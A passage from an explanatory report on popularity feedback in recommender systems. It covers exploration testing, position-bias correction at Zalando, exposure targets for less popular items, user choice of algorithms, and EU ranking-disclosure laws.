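How much testing is worthwhile depends on how long the site can use what it learns. The table shows the expected total downloads if the site finishes its tests and then gives everyone else the best song it knows. For simplicity, the totals assume that the tests are error-free.

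| New songs tested | Downloads from 1,000 listeners | Downloads from 10,000 listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 472 | 5,245 |
| 30 | 381 | 5,704 |
| 50 | 240 | 5,631 |

With 1,000 listeners, ten tests are better than none, but thirty are worse than none. With 10,000 listeners, thirty tests are better than ten. It therefore makes sense to test more in a music catalogue than on a page of today's news, where most of the audience may have left before the tests produce any useful results.

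Listeners who take part in the tests mostly hear worse songs, and the benefit goes to later listeners. Individuals have little reason to volunteer, so the site has to arrange the tests itself.

The number of downloads needed to find a good new song also depends on the quality of what people submit. If only one new song in a hundred is good, finding one takes about 390 downloads instead of 32. A site where anyone can upload thousands of poor items therefore needs some way to screen them first, and screening may again favor established makers.

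The reserved places also have to be visible. If only 2% of visitors try the song in a reserved slot near the bottom of the page, the site needs 1,000 visitors to test it on 20 people. The animal-picture experiment reserved places for newcomers but did not compare different numbers of reserved places.

### Giving more weight to clicks from low positions

A recommender can also keep its order and correct the data from which it learns. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, start from the standard model of clicks. It implies that a site can estimate relevance by dividing each click by the chance that the user saw the item:

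estimated relevance = (sum of 1 ÷ chance of being seen, over all the item's clicks) ÷ number of times the site showed it

A click in a position that only one user in ten sees therefore counts as ten clicks.

| Song | Times on the page | Chance of being seen | Clicks | Raw click rate | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100% | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 1,000 | 10% | 40 | 4% | 40% |
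| C | 20 | 5% | 1 | 5% | 100% |

The correction shows that B is probably better than A, even though A has more than seven times as many clicks. But the estimate for C is almost useless. If C's true relevance is 40%, about two times in three it will get no clicks, and its estimate will be zero. Otherwise, its estimate will be 100% or more. Engineers can cap the weights to avoid such extremes, but then items in low positions look less relevant than they are. This method also cannot replace testing, because a song that the site never shows has no clicks to reweight.

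Because such weights are unstable, Dzhoha and colleagues used a related method on the fashion site Zalando. They gave the ranking model each item's past position during training, so the model could attribute some clicks to position instead of relevance. When the model ranked new lists, they gave every item the same default position. The training data covered 250 million browsing and search sessions.

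They first tested three strengths of the correction on past data. The weakest lowered the average popularity of the top six items by 4.3% with no significant change in relevance. The strongest lowered it by 14.7% but reduced relevance by 2.7%. They chose the weakest for a live test, randomly assigning customers to the old or the new model for several weeks.

In the live test, the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%. The share of the catalogue that accounted for 10% of all interactions rose by 3.1% (for example, from 1% of items to 1.03%). Customer engagement and financial results did not change significantly. This is the best evidence here that a working shop can reduce the advantage of popular items with little or no loss of engagement or income. But the change was small, and the test lasted only a few weeks, so the effect of years of retraining on the corrected data is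 unknown.

### Exposure targets for less popular items

A site can instead directly set how much exposure less popular items get. Suppose it has 1,000 places to fill, each seen by one user, and gives 200 of them to less popular items. If 30% of users download these items when shown them, compared with 40% for popular items, total downloads fall from 400 to 380. If the less popular items had only been unlucky and users download them at the same 40% rate, total downloads stay at 400.

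A target for unpopular items helps bad items along with unlucky ones, unlike fairness of exposure, which takes relevance into account. The target also penalises success, because an item that becomes popular loses its protected places.

*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that introduces less popular items gradually, to try to reduce the downside for users. One part of the system chooses a target, a point near less popular items in the model's map of tastes. The other part picks recommendations close to the target that the user is still likely to enjoy. After several recommendations, the system sets a new target.

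The tests used simulated users, built from two sets of records of people watching short videos. Exposure under the system was less unequal than under seven other methods in every comparison, but the Gini coefficient was still between 0.95 and 0.98, compared with 0.98 to almost 1 for the other methods. Total simulated satisfaction was about 60% to 100% higher than under the best alternative.

Much of that gain may come from how the researchers designed their simulated users, who left after three recommendations in a row from the most popular 20% of items. A system that avoids popular items therefore keeps these users longer, which gives them more time to accumulate satisfaction. On one of the two datasets, satisfaction per recommendation was lower than under a method that ignored fairness (0.36 compared with 0.42). Real users may not leave after seeing several popular videos in a row, so the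 simulation does not establish that the target would be harmless or beneficial in practice.

The method is also meant to change what users like, as well as find items that suit them. Xia and colleagues treat this as a way to reconcile users with fairness, but users might reasonably object to a site that steers their tastes to benefit its suppliers.

### Letting users choose the algorithm

If users could choose among ranking rules, the same early clicks would no longer determine what everyone sees. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds. But choice weakens the feedback only if enough people pick rules that depend less on popularity.

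*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015) reports that most people who used a control for switching recommenders tried a few and then stopped changing the setting. The most popular choice was matrix factorisation, which people chose much more often than a list without personalisation. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. Users' choices may have served them well, but nothing suggests that they considered the effect on unknown makers.

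Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people recognise and value a ranking that serves their interests. The online experiment, run in 2024, used lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10 instead of products. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by each person's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. The 284 participants in the final sample made ten choices with each algorithm, knowing the two only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

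The biased algorithm reduced the average value of the chosen lotteries by $0.70. Participants adapted somewhat, taking the top lottery only 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the better algorithm. They then received $1, which they could spend to change the odds of getting either algorithm for another ten rounds. On average, they paid $0.14 towards the better one. The amount they paid was almost unrelated to how much they had personally gained from it.

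Schleef concludes that offering a choice may not be enough to protect consumers. The payment is a weak test of this because nobody could expect to recover the price in winnings, so even a participant who understood both algorithms perfectly had no financial reason to pay. The experiment also had no popularity ranking, and one person's choices did not affect what others saw.

Even well-informed users might prefer a popularity ranking, because trying unknown songs mainly benefits later listeners and the songs' makers.

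### What disclosure laws change

The European Union requires platforms to explain their rankings but mostly lets them choose the rules. Since July 2020, its Platform-to-Business Regulation has required online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings and the relative importance of each. They must also say whether businesses can pay for a better position, but need not publish their algorithms. Since May 2022, consumer law has required marketplaces to tell shoppers the main factors behind their search results.

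The Digital Services Act extended such duties to recommender systems. Since February 2024, all but the smallest platforms have had to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation because it overlaps with newer laws. The repeal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The proposal left the Digital Services Act's recommender rules in place.

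The Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure and forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Schleef points out that even an unbiased algorithm may produce biased rankings if it learns from purchases made under a biased algorithm. A ban on favouritism therefore does not automatically remove the leads that favouritism created.

A marketplace can satisfy a disclosure rule by stating that it ranks products by sales, and the feedback continues as before. Disclosure could weaken the feedback if it led shoppers to look further down the page. In the 45/55 example, suppose that after disclosure the top slot multiplied an item's odds by 1.5 instead of 2. The worse item would still end up permanently on top in about 25% of histories, down from 36%. Sellers who learn from the disclosure that sales determine rank also have a reason to buy fake orders.

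The option without profiling can itself be a popularity ranking. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, replaced personal recommendations with videos popular in the user's area and around the world.
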